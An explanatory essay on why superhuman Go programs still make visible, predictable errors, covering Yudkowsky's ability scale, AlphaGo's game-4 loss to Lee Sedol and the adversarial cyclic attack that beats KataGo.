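# Strongly superhuman but not efficient: why an AI can beat masters and still make visibly wrong moves

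## What it means to be far stronger than human masters and still not efficient

A computer program can beat every human player of a game and still make moves that a good human player can show to be wrong. The best-known case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, fencing off territory and capturing any enemy stones they surround. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) reported in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* that an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo, in 2022. Pelrine won because he had a plan that KataGo answered badly, not because he had become a better all-round player than Lee Sedol.

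A program can beat human masters and still make visibly wrong moves because a match score averages its play over the positions that come up in ordinary games. It can be far ahead on that average and still handle some kinds of position worse than an amateur would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, calls such a program strongly superhuman but not efficient. Both terms come from a scale he drew up to compare an AI with the people who build or operate it.

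### The scale of relative ability

| Level | Meaning | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The program can do nothing its operators cannot do | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker than its operators, but capable of a surprising move | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
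| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to its play | Chess in about 2016, when teams of a human and a computer began losing to computers alone |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above human performance, or winning in ways that people do not understand | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
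| Optimal | Impossible to improve on | Checkers in 2007 |

A program does not always reach the levels in the list in order. One that plays tic-tac-toe optimally is not superhuman, because anyone can learn to play the game perfectly in an afternoon. In a rich domain, a program can be strongly superhuman without being efficient, even though "strongly superhuman" is the higher level in the list. It can still have what Yudkowsky calls strange weak spots, recognisable classes of positions in which it repeatedly errs.

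"Strongly superhuman" has two definitions. In Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry on an AI alignment website to which Yudkowsky contributed, it means better than all humans by a significant margin, while a weakly superhuman program beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. The scale above instead requires either that the domain's ceiling be far above human ability, as with the speed of arithmetic, or that the domain be so rich that people miss its main principles and cannot see how they lost. Go masters who had thought they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play revised that to three or four after encountering AlphaGo. A match can show whether a program has a significant margin over humans, but not whether the losers understood its moves, which is harder to measure. Programs that are strongly superhuman at Go seem to meet both definitions.

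### Efficiency, and efficient relative to whom

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to a person, within some domain, when it never makes a real error that the person could systematically predict in advance. The agent is epistemically efficient if the person cannot tell in which direction its estimates will be off. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own goals, as the best strategy the person can think of. In symbols, if the agent follows policy π₀ and U measures success at its goals, the person cannot produce a policy π₁ with E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀].

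The stock market is the model for this idea of efficiency. Prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, in the sense that they later jump, but hardly anyone can reliably predict from public information which way they will jump over the next month. Someone who claims to have spotted a 10% mispricing is therefore probably mistaken. Yudkowsky (2016) applied the same reasoning to Go in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. If an onlooker thinks X is the best move and the program plays Y, the onlooker should conclude that X was worse than it looked or Y was better. AlphaGo lost the next game after he posted this, and he amended his verdict to "superhuman with bugs". Arbital acknowledges a limit to the analogy. Market prices are estimates, so they illustrate only the epistemic half of the idea, and markets don't choose strategies the way a chess program chooses moves.

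Whether an engine seems efficient depends largely on the observer. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a chess engine from 1985, whose habits an amateur could name ("it likes to move its queen"), with one from 2015, in which an ordinary person without a computer can find no habit except making winning moves. A grandmaster with hours to think may be able to find others, and so may an amateur with a second engine. The Arbital entries and Yudkowsky's essay differ on whether the best engines are efficient relative to the best players.

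Predicting an error is also different from predicting a result or a move. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the same theme, uses the example of an onlooker who is confident that Garry Kasparov will win a game of chess but doesn't know what he will play next. Someone who could always predict his next move would be as good as he is. Predicting an error takes much less skill, because the onlooker only needs to know a type of position and how play there will go wrong.

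### How the programs choose moves

KataGo and similar programs share one design, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. A policy network gives every possible next move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win. The two are usually branches of a single neural network. The program then runs a tree search, looking ahead through possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines for one move is its number of visits. Some researchers count "simulations" or "playouts" instead, which are nearly equivalent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the policy as controlling the breadth of the search and the value estimate as controlling its depth, since an estimate can replace playing a line out to the end.

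When it is the program's own turn in the imagined game, the search follows the move with the highest total of

average value + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high p and few visits. A strong move with a p close to zero may therefore go unvisited for a very long time, and a program with a small search budget may never visit it.

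The networks learn by self-play, in which the program plays games against copies of itself. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started with the rules and random moves and was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Its policy network is trained to imitate the search's choices, and its value network is trained to predict the winner. As the networks improve, so does the search, which then produces better games for training. New games replace old ones in the training data, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

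### Two measures of strength

Elo ratings put players on one scale, on which the difference between two players predicts their average score. A player with a lead of D points should score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 400 points means about 91%. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they studied has a rating of about 2,738 without any search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4,500 with 512 playouts per move. The top human stood at 3,845. By the formula, KataGo should take nearly 98% of the points from him. The estimate rests on a chain of comparisons between programs, and it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Elo has no way to record a cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors, and Pelrine's win is a hint that Go has cycles too.

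Exploitability does not rest on that assumption. It is the most that the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed strategy, beyond the fair value of the game:

exploitability = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is what perfect play would secure and v(π, b(π)) is what strategy π gets against its worst opponent. (With two seats at the table, the usual figure is the average over both.) A player who always shows rock does well against someone who favours scissors and loses every round to someone who has noticed. A player who picks at random has an exploitability of zero.

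Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that match results give only a relative ranking, while exploitability is absolute. But they also note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. No one can calculate exploitability for Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points, so researchers train an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. The adversary's gains give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The amount of training the adversary needs also gives some idea of how well hidden the weakness was.

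High exploitability alone does not show that an AI is inefficient. If only another machine could find and carry out the winning line, the AI might still be efficient relative to every living human.

### Real, visible and predictable errors

A real error is a move that lowers the result the player could have secured with correct play. Whether a move is an error depends on the rules of the game, not on anyone's opinion. Many real errors stay invisible. Developers of Go programs have found positions, some from famous problems, in which the network gives the best move a probability of almost zero. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) observes that the losing choice in such positions looks reasonable to amateurs even after they know the answer.

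Other errors are visible to an expert, or even to a beginner, once the program has played them. Lan and colleagues searched for such errors by taking positions from recorded games, adding one or two stones where they made no difference, and looking for cases in which the program dropped a good move for a losing one. In one example KataGo, with 50 simulations, saves four of its own stones and passes up the chance to kill a far larger enemy group. The researchers then showed a sample of the errors to three amateurs. The amateurs could confirm every error the network made without search but only 70% of those the program made with search, because search removes the crudest mistakes and leaves the subtle ones.

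These amateurs had help, since they also saw the original position and the program's correct move there. Wang and colleagues also object that the added stones give the program a false history, in which it seems to have just chosen a poor move itself. Even if we set both problems aside, the experiment shows only that amateurs could recognise the blunders after a computer search had found the positions. That alone does not show that KataGo is inefficient relative to them.

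A predictable error does contradict efficiency directly. An expert can say beforehand what sort of position will cause the mistake, and be right often enough to rule out luck. Human experts learned the strategy of Wang and colleagues' adversary and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently. A program can stop being efficient in this way without changing at all. KataGo was the same program before and after the experts studied the adversary's games, but afterward they could predict its mistakes.

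The instrumental wording is stricter. Taken literally, a program fails it if a master has a better move in mind in even a single position. The general definition is more useful because it includes the word "systematically". A master who disagrees with a program a thousand times will occasionally be right by accident, and under the general definition those accidents don't count against the program.

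### How a weaker judge can prove an error

A player who would lose every game to a program can still prove that one of its moves was a mistake, because confirming a mistake usually takes less skill than avoiding it.

The clearest proof that a player has made a mistake comes from an oracle, a solver or table that gives the provably correct value of a position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses two, one for Chomp and one for Connect Four. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. The solver gives each position a whole number, its Grundy number, which is zero exactly when the player to move is lost. A player in a winning position must therefore move to a position whose number is zero, and any other move gives up the win. In Connect Four, the solver's score is positive for a forced win,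 zero for a draw and negative for a loss, and faster wins score higher. A move that only delays a certain win therefore also lowers the score, so a lower score shows a real error only when the result changes from a win to a draw, or from either to a loss.

Most games of interest have no oracle that covers the whole game, but an opponent can still show that a move was wrong by playing on and winning. This is most convincing when the damage is obvious, such as the capture of a large group of stones, and when the opponent can do it again. A single loss proves less, because a program that loses from a winning position must have made a mistake somewhere, but not necessarily at the criticized move.

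Sometimes a program's own estimates show that it has made a mistake. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a position from a master-level game in which the chess engine Leela Chess Zero recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning chances at 68%. After that move, its estimate was 0%. Playing the engine's preferred move should hardly change its estimate, so one of the two figures had to be badly wrong. The 68% was wrong because the rook move gives White a mating attack.

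The same logic applies to evaluations as well as moves. If two positions must have the same value because one is the other with the colours and sides swapped, then different evaluations of them cannot both be right. Fluri and colleagues give the general rule that whenever some relation P holds among the inputs, a relation Q must hold among the true answers, so a model whose outputs violate Q is wrong about at least one of them. A novice can use this rule to find errors in an engine that beats grandmasters, but it doesn't show which evaluation is wrong or whether the error would ever lead to a bad move.

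The last way to show that a move is a mistake is to consult a stronger program, which is the most common method and the one most open to dispute. Lan and colleagues judged KataGo with an "examiner", which was KataGo itself running 800 simulations. Because the examiner could share the blind spot being tested, they forced it to consider the move that had been right before they added the stones. An examiner that counts points can also mark harmless moves as errors, because a program that is safely ahead often gives up points without lowering its chance of winning. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that, counted this way, the error rate was 0.21 for Go programs and 0.05 for human professionals. In positions where the outcome was still uncertain, the programs' rate fell to 0.021, less than half that of the professionals.

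## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: moves that only looked wrong and moves that were wrong

In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played several moves that experts took for mistakes but that probably weren't, and at least one that threw away a winning position. DeepMind, the Google company that built the program, staged the five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Lee had won 18 international titles. Each side had two hours and then three overtime periods of a minute each. White received 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point made draws impossible. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running record of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth after 180 moves, and won the fifth after 280.

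### Move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. The usual objection to a fifth-line shoulder hit is that it lets the opponent build territory along the fourth line, and that this territory is worth more than the pressure from above.

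*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of the moment. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, recalls that Go players wondered whether the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, Marc Lanctot and his colleagues spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

AlphaGo had broken with convention earlier in the game. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, points to move 13, which left the bottom of the board when a professional would have extended there first, and to move 15, a small threat that professionals usually save for much later. By his account, move 37 made the whole sequence work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in the area.

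AlphaGo won the game, but that does not prove move 37 was good. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional who commented on the game, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review by AI Sensei using KataGo, provides better evidence. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. It shares AlphaGo's general design and may share some of its errors, so its agreement isn't proof either. Still, the case against move 37 was a rule of thumb about which line to play on, which is much weaker evidence than a continuation that punishes the move.

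### Points given away in won positions

The professionals also had trouble telling who was winning. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the middle of game 2, when the commentators could not say who was ahead. A viewer who tuned in to the game around move 150 wrote in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that a top professional had said Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in declining one fight.

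It is hard to tell which of AlphaGo's moves were wrong, partly because people judge a Go position largely by counting territory. AlphaGo chose its moves to maximise its chance of winning, so a half-point win counted as much as a fifty-point win.

Suppose AlphaGo is ahead late in a game and has two moves to choose from (the figures here are invented). The first closes off the last dangerous area and gives a 99% chance of winning, most likely by half a point. The second fights for more and gives a 97% chance of winning, most likely by fifteen points. AlphaGo plays the first, which would lose one game in a hundred, while the second would lose three. A spectator who counts only territory would think the program had wasted 14.5 points. A move that gives up points without lowering the chance of winning is called a slack move.

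A human player might still want the bigger lead as a cushion against miscounting. The program's 99% estimate is supposed to allow for that already, but slack moves are harmless only if the estimate is sound. If the program has misjudged one corner by ten points, the mistake could wipe out a half-point lead but not a fifteen-point one.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* shows how badly slack moves can distort a count of errors. The researchers used KataGo, at 1,000 visits per position, to check 200 tournament games between programs and 200 between human professionals, and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points. The programs erred about four times as often as the professionals by this count, and their error rate rose above 25% late in the game.

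The researchers trace the gap to two habits. Programs with more than a 90% chance of winning gave away points to simplify the position. Programs with less than a 5% chance often played on where a human would have resigned, and made hopeless invasions of secure territory. Each stone they lost this way added to their errors. The researchers then cut off every game when the win rate first left the 10% to 90% range. In the contested positions that remained, the professionals' error rate had hardly changed, at 0.044, while the programs' error rate was 0.021.

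This comparison also has weaknesses. KataGo was the referee, and it may favour programs built like itself, although it did not play in any of the games. The researchers acknowledge that it can also misjudge certain arrangements of stones. The programs ranged from amateur strength to superhuman, so 0.021 is an average across all of them and doesn't show how often the best ones err.

The two sets of contested positions also differ. Programs tended to turn a small early lead into a decisive one, so more of their contested moves come from the opening, where professionals make almost no errors either. The programs' error rate stayed low at every stage, so they still have an advantage over the professionals, but the ratio between the two averages probably exaggerates it.

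### Game 4: move 78 and the reply

In the fourth game Lee, playing White, took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, planning to invade it late. According to Michael Redmond, an American professional who commented on the match, Lee had been trying this strategy without success since game 2 (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Then, at move 78, Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake.

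AlphaGo's estimate of its own winning chances did not immediately reflect its mistake. Tracy's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* reports that Hassabis first announced on Twitter that AlphaGo had become confused at move 87, then corrected himself and named move 79. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes his explanation that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that this figure fell sharply only at move 87, after AlphaGo had played three more moves.

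Redmond and other commentators called move 78 brilliant, but after reviewing the game carefully, Redmond was convinced that the move didn't work. Players in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum discussion that began right after the game, reached a similar view. One of them thought a reply at L10, the point next to Lee's stone, would probably have made the game much harder for Lee.

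Analysis with later engines mostly supports this. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. The evidence from Leela Zero, an open-source program, is less clear. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018), one forum user was disappointed that the wedge was not even the best local move, and another asked whether Leela Zero had also failed to find the reply at L10.

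If Redmond and KataGo are right, AlphaGo was winning before it played move 79 and losing within a few moves, so move 79 was a real error. Lee's move 78 probably wasn't an error, because a move that fails against the best reply doesn't worsen the result if every other move fails too.

That would change if Lee had a winning move available and missed it. A user in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero for analysis* recalled some professionals saying in live commentaries that the wedge failed to L10 but could have worked if Lee had first played at G11. In that case, Lee and AlphaGo made real errors one after the other. If the recollection is accurate, human experts also saw a better reply to the wedge while the game was still going on, so AlphaGo would fail the strictest version of instrumental efficiency.

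### Why AlphaGo went wrong

AlphaGo had hardly prepared for the wedge. A user in the discussion of *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee playing it at less than one in 10,000. The user guessed that this figure came from the policy network. If so, the search formula explains why AlphaGo was so unprepared, because it gives an unvisited move with a probability of 0.0001 a bonus only 1/3,000 as large as one with a probability of 0.3.

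AlphaGo had neglected move 78, but that does not fully explain its mistake at move 79. After Lee played move 78, AlphaGo could search from the new position, and it still chose the wrong reply.

One possible explanation is the horizon effect, a weakness known from early chess programs. A program that searches ten moves ahead misses a loss on the eleventh. The effect can also make a program throw material away. Suppose its bishop is trapped and will fall eight moves from now, counting both sides' moves. By sacrificing two pawns that the opponent must stop to capture, the program can delay that loss to the twelfth move, beyond its search. Losing two pawns scores better than losing a bishop, so the program gives up the pawns and later loses the bishop as well.

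AlphaGo searched far down the lines its networks favoured and only a short way down the rest, rather than to a fixed depth. A decisive reply could therefore lie beyond its horizon simply because it came at the end of a line the search had rarely visited.

Right after the game, Hassabis said the DeepMind team didn't yet know what had happened. Silver gave a more general explanation in a statement printed by the news site beSUCCESS. He said that because AlphaGo learned from self-play, it was hard to predict where the "holes in its knowledge" would be, or to find them through internal testing alone. A strong opponent might push the program into one.

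Aja Huang of DeepMind gave a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. wineandgolover started a forum thread about it, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, where another user copied out Huang's slide on game 4. The slide listed two explanations, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, with the answer lying too deep in the search tree. The other was a weakness in the value network from training on too few similar positions.

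These two explanations are linked, because stopping a search early does no harm if the value network correctly judges the positions where the search stops. AlphaGo needed to look deeper only because its value network misjudged them. Huang also said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly, and the user who took notes understood that DeepMind had achieved this mostly by training the program further. Further training can improve the value network's judgement, but it can also improve the policy network so that the search reaches the right line sooner. We therefore can't infer from the fix how much each of the two problems contributed to the mistake.

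It is plausible that AlphaGo had seen few similar positions in training. According to the same notes, its policy network first learned from 30 million positions in online games between strong amateurs, and its value network learned from 30 million games of self-play. If the program gave the wedge a one in 10,000 chance, it would rarely have played moves like it against itself.

### The weak moves that followed

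The moves that looked worst to spectators came after AlphaGo had already fallen behind. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, singles out moves 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and such moves either lose points or use up chances that AlphaGo might have needed later. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* describes the same behavior in tournament programs and calls it desperation play.

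Desperate moves have the same source as slack moves. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning gives no weight to points, whether it is far ahead or far behind. When every sensible move has a low estimated chance of winning, a hopeless threat scores almost as well as a solid defence. It may even score slightly better, because the search has examined a few lines in which the opponent fails to answer. The horizon effect could add to this, since a threat that demands a reply delays the bad outcome by two moves. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, an essay by a machine-learning specialist, noted that AlphaGo's weak moves in game 4 felt like those of old chess programs with horizon trouble. The specialist thought the cause was related but not identical, because the two kinds of program search differently.

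If AlphaGo's position was already lost, moves 87 and 161 were not real errors, since they could not change the result against correct play. They may still have lost AlphaGo the game in practice. By the end, Lee had used all his regular time and two of his three overtime periods. He was tired and had a minute per move, so he would have had more chances to go wrong if AlphaGo had kept the position solid and complicated.

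### Game 5: an apparent mistake that AlphaGo survived

After his win, Lee said he had found weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). The fifth game tested that claim. Lee asked to play Black to show that he could win with either colour, and he again began by taking territory.

Early on, Redmond thought that move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. In *Challenge Match*, a commentary published by DeepMind, Fan, Gu and Zhou found move 58 the strangest moment of the game. Many commentators had already spotted a strong continuation for AlphaGo, but it instead made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo, called the choice foolish for a human looking for the best move. He then checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had hardly changed.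 He concluded that, unlike in game 4, AlphaGo was not confused.

A steady estimate is poor evidence for that conclusion, because AlphaGo's estimate had also held up after move 79 in game 4. The later play is better evidence, because the dead stones turned out to have some use. AlphaGo's move 60, at the bottom, would have failed earlier, but Lee could no longer refute it because of the change on the left. AlphaGo's estimate was 56% after move 26, passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% at move 144.

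Lee also helped AlphaGo at move 79, when he retreated to safety instead of pushing out into the centre as he normally would have, perhaps because he was pleased with the stones he had captured. According to AlphaGo's analysis, pushing out would have left the outcome uncertain. Fan and colleagues concede that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game early. So move 58 may well have been inferior without losing a won game.

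By Redmond's account, Lee followed much the same strategy in every game from the second on, and it worked only in game 4. Someone who predicts an error four times and is right once may have been lucky. AlphaGo made a real error in game 4 that professionals could recognise, but there is little sign that Lee or anyone else could have systematically predicted it. On the general definition, then, the game does not show that AlphaGo was inefficient relative to Lee.

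### Later versions

DeepMind fixed how AlphaGo handled the position after move 78, and someone in the Leiden audience asked Huang how many similar weaknesses it had. Fixing one known weakness is little evidence of how many others there are, especially when the developers have no reliable way to look for them.

Even so, later versions were much stronger. In May 2017, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in a series discussed in Google's *AlphaGo’s next move*. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

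AlphaGo Zero also gave professionals more reason to doubt their own objections. According to Silver's account in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, over forty days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that humans had developed over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study these replacements, though an expert who had seen one in 2015 would probably have called it a mistake.

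These results are strong evidence that the later versions were better at Go than any human, but weaker evidence that their weaknesses were gone. Three games against Ke Jie cover few of the positions that can arise in Go. An earlier version of AlphaGo, trained in much the same way, was less likely than some other opponents to lead the game into an unfamiliar kind of position.

### Yudkowsky before and after game 4

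Yudkowsky wrote his essay on the match after game 2 and posted it while AlphaGo was winning game 3. He thought Lee was probably far outclassed, and that AlphaGo might win even if Lee started with an extra stone. Some professionals believed that the early games had gone well for Lee before turning in AlphaGo's favour. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had instead fallen slowly from the start, because of small mistakes that humans could not recognise, and that AlphaGo had no reason to build a visible lead because half a point was enough. He laughed at the professionals who thought they had caught the program making mistakes.

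Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that analysis with several superhuman programs, a few years later, would show whether his account of the first three games was right. But he set no such test for his general rule that an onlooker who disagrees with AlphaGo should doubt his own judgement first.

After game 4 he added two notes. In one, he said AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to follow, but a few really were stupid. He also became less sure that the earlier games had looked even because AlphaGo was so efficient that it never took more than it needed. A quirk of its search method might have made them look even instead.

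Move 37 fits his original rule well, but move 79 breaks it. AlphaGo was equally strong in both games, so an onlooker could not have used its strength alone to decide which move to trust. Critics of move 37 appealed to a convention, while critics of move 79 could name a better reply. That difference affects how far to trust an expert's objection to any strong program.

In the other note, Yudkowsky introduced the "Kasparov Window", a range of ability in which a program is partly superhuman but still has weaknesses that a human can understand and exploit, and sometimes use to win. He had expected this range to be narrow, but after AlphaGo's loss he thought it might be wider. He believed chess programs had passed through it years before.

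Lee said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). His one win shows that a human could sometimes beat the program, but not that he understood its weakness well enough to exploit it again. Other players later understood a weakness in KataGo well enough to beat it repeatedly, using a simple plan to capture its large groups.

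## KataGo: a top Go program that loses large groups to a simple plan

The plan came from another program, which researchers trained in 2022 to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues presented its method at a machine-learning conference the following year. KataGo was then the strongest Go program that anyone could download, and amateurs and professionals had been practising against it and checking their games with it since 2019. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

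### How stones live and die

A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the grid lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

A group cannot be captured if it encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties, and the other eye would keep the group alive. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead. Players usually leave dead stones where they are, because the opponent can capture them at any time and gains nothing by hurrying.

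Dead stones can still be saved if the stones surrounding them are also at risk of capture. When neither group has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties. The plan against KataGo sets up such a race, and KataGo responds too late.

### The attack on the board

Wang and colleagues call the plan the cyclic attack because its target is a group that loops around and connects to itself. They analyse one typical game in detail, in which the adversary plays White and KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move.

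The adversary opened badly. KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage from there. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board that any player would normally have considered dead. It played most of its other stones near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often ignores moves in areas where it is already strong.

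From move 74, the adversary built a wall around the KataGo stones that surrounded its small group. This took more than a hundred moves, while KataGo's stones joined into a ring, trapped between the "dead" stones inside it and the wall outside. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had been playing for a few months might have found a way to save it. KataGo didn't, and it had no chance of recovering in the remaining 109 moves.

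The simplified diagram below shows the end of such a race. W is the adversary, B is KataGo, and the asterisk is an empty point.

```
W W W W W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W W W B W
W B W W * B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

The asterisk marks the last liberty of both the black ring and the white stones inside it. If White plays there first, White captures all sixteen black stones, but if Black does, Black captures the eight white stones and the ring has plenty of room for two eyes. Rings in real games are larger and less regular, and White has usually made the capture certain several moves before this point.

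### Training against a frozen victim

Self-play trains a program to do well against itself, which is different from finding another program's faults. Wang and colleagues therefore had the adversary play a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. They trained the adversary only on its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. They did not use the weights of KataGo's network, but they could give it any position and read its output, as can anyone who downloads KataGo.

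They also changed the search. An ordinary program predicts its opponent's replies with its own networks, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is the same program. The adversary plays nothing like KataGo, so its search consults KataGo's policy network instead:

- On the adversary's turn, follow the move with the highest total in the usual search formula.
- On KataGo's turn, draw a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.

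Suppose a move by the adversary loses to one particular reply and wins against all others, and KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of 2% (the figures are invented). An ordinary search would eventually reject the move, because it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. The adversary's search samples replies from KataGo's policy network, so it draws the losing reply only one time in fifty and estimates the move's chance of winning at about 98%. It can therefore find moves that are bad in general but good against KataGo.

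The prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search, because search sometimes leads KataGo to a reply to which its policy network gives a low probability. The researchers also built a version that runs KataGo's search at every simulated KataGo turn, but running the full search multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits. They tried a version that needs less computation on five positions in which the adversary had made a move that gave up a win against KataGo with a million visits. In all five, the adversary found the right move once it gave the simulated KataGo enough visits. The number needed ranged from 10 to 100,000.

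The adversary's network started out random and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first matched it against a snapshot from early in KataGo's training that played without search. Whenever the adversary won more than a set share of its games (half at first, three quarters later), they gave it a stronger opponent. Once it was playing the strongest network, they raised KataGo's visits in stages to 131,072.

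Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo. That estimate is a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### The passing trick

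The first adversary the researchers trained this way used a different trick. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo passed too, and two passes in a row end the game.

Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. The researchers scored the games by a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computers can apply without the players having to agree. These rules remove only stones that are provably dead, and they count an empty area for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The scattered stones stayed on the board, so KataGo lost most of its territory, while the adversary kept its corner. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86 on average.

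This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted it had found a real fault. They reply that passing was a real error under the rules of these games, because KataGo had trained on those rules and they had set it to play by them, with its options for human-style play switched off.

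The trick is still weak evidence that a superhuman program makes visible mistakes. An expert judging the position by human rules would have thought KataGo had won and could safely pass. The trick also stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move, well below the 128 or so that the researchers estimate it needs to surpass the best humans. They blocked the trick with a simple patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this adversary found the cyclic attack.

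### Results at different search settings

| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The perfect score means less than it seems, because KataGo without search is only about as strong as a weak professional. The results at 4,096 visits matter most, since KataGo is far stronger than any human at that setting and the samples are large. The patch causes errors in some positions where passing is the right move, but the adversary won slightly more often without it, so the patch doesn't explain its wins.

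The last figure is less certain because it comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could easily be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. The researchers also had to split KataGo's search into 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, which tends to weaken a search with a given number of visits. But ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so few people could protect KataGo by searching more than this.

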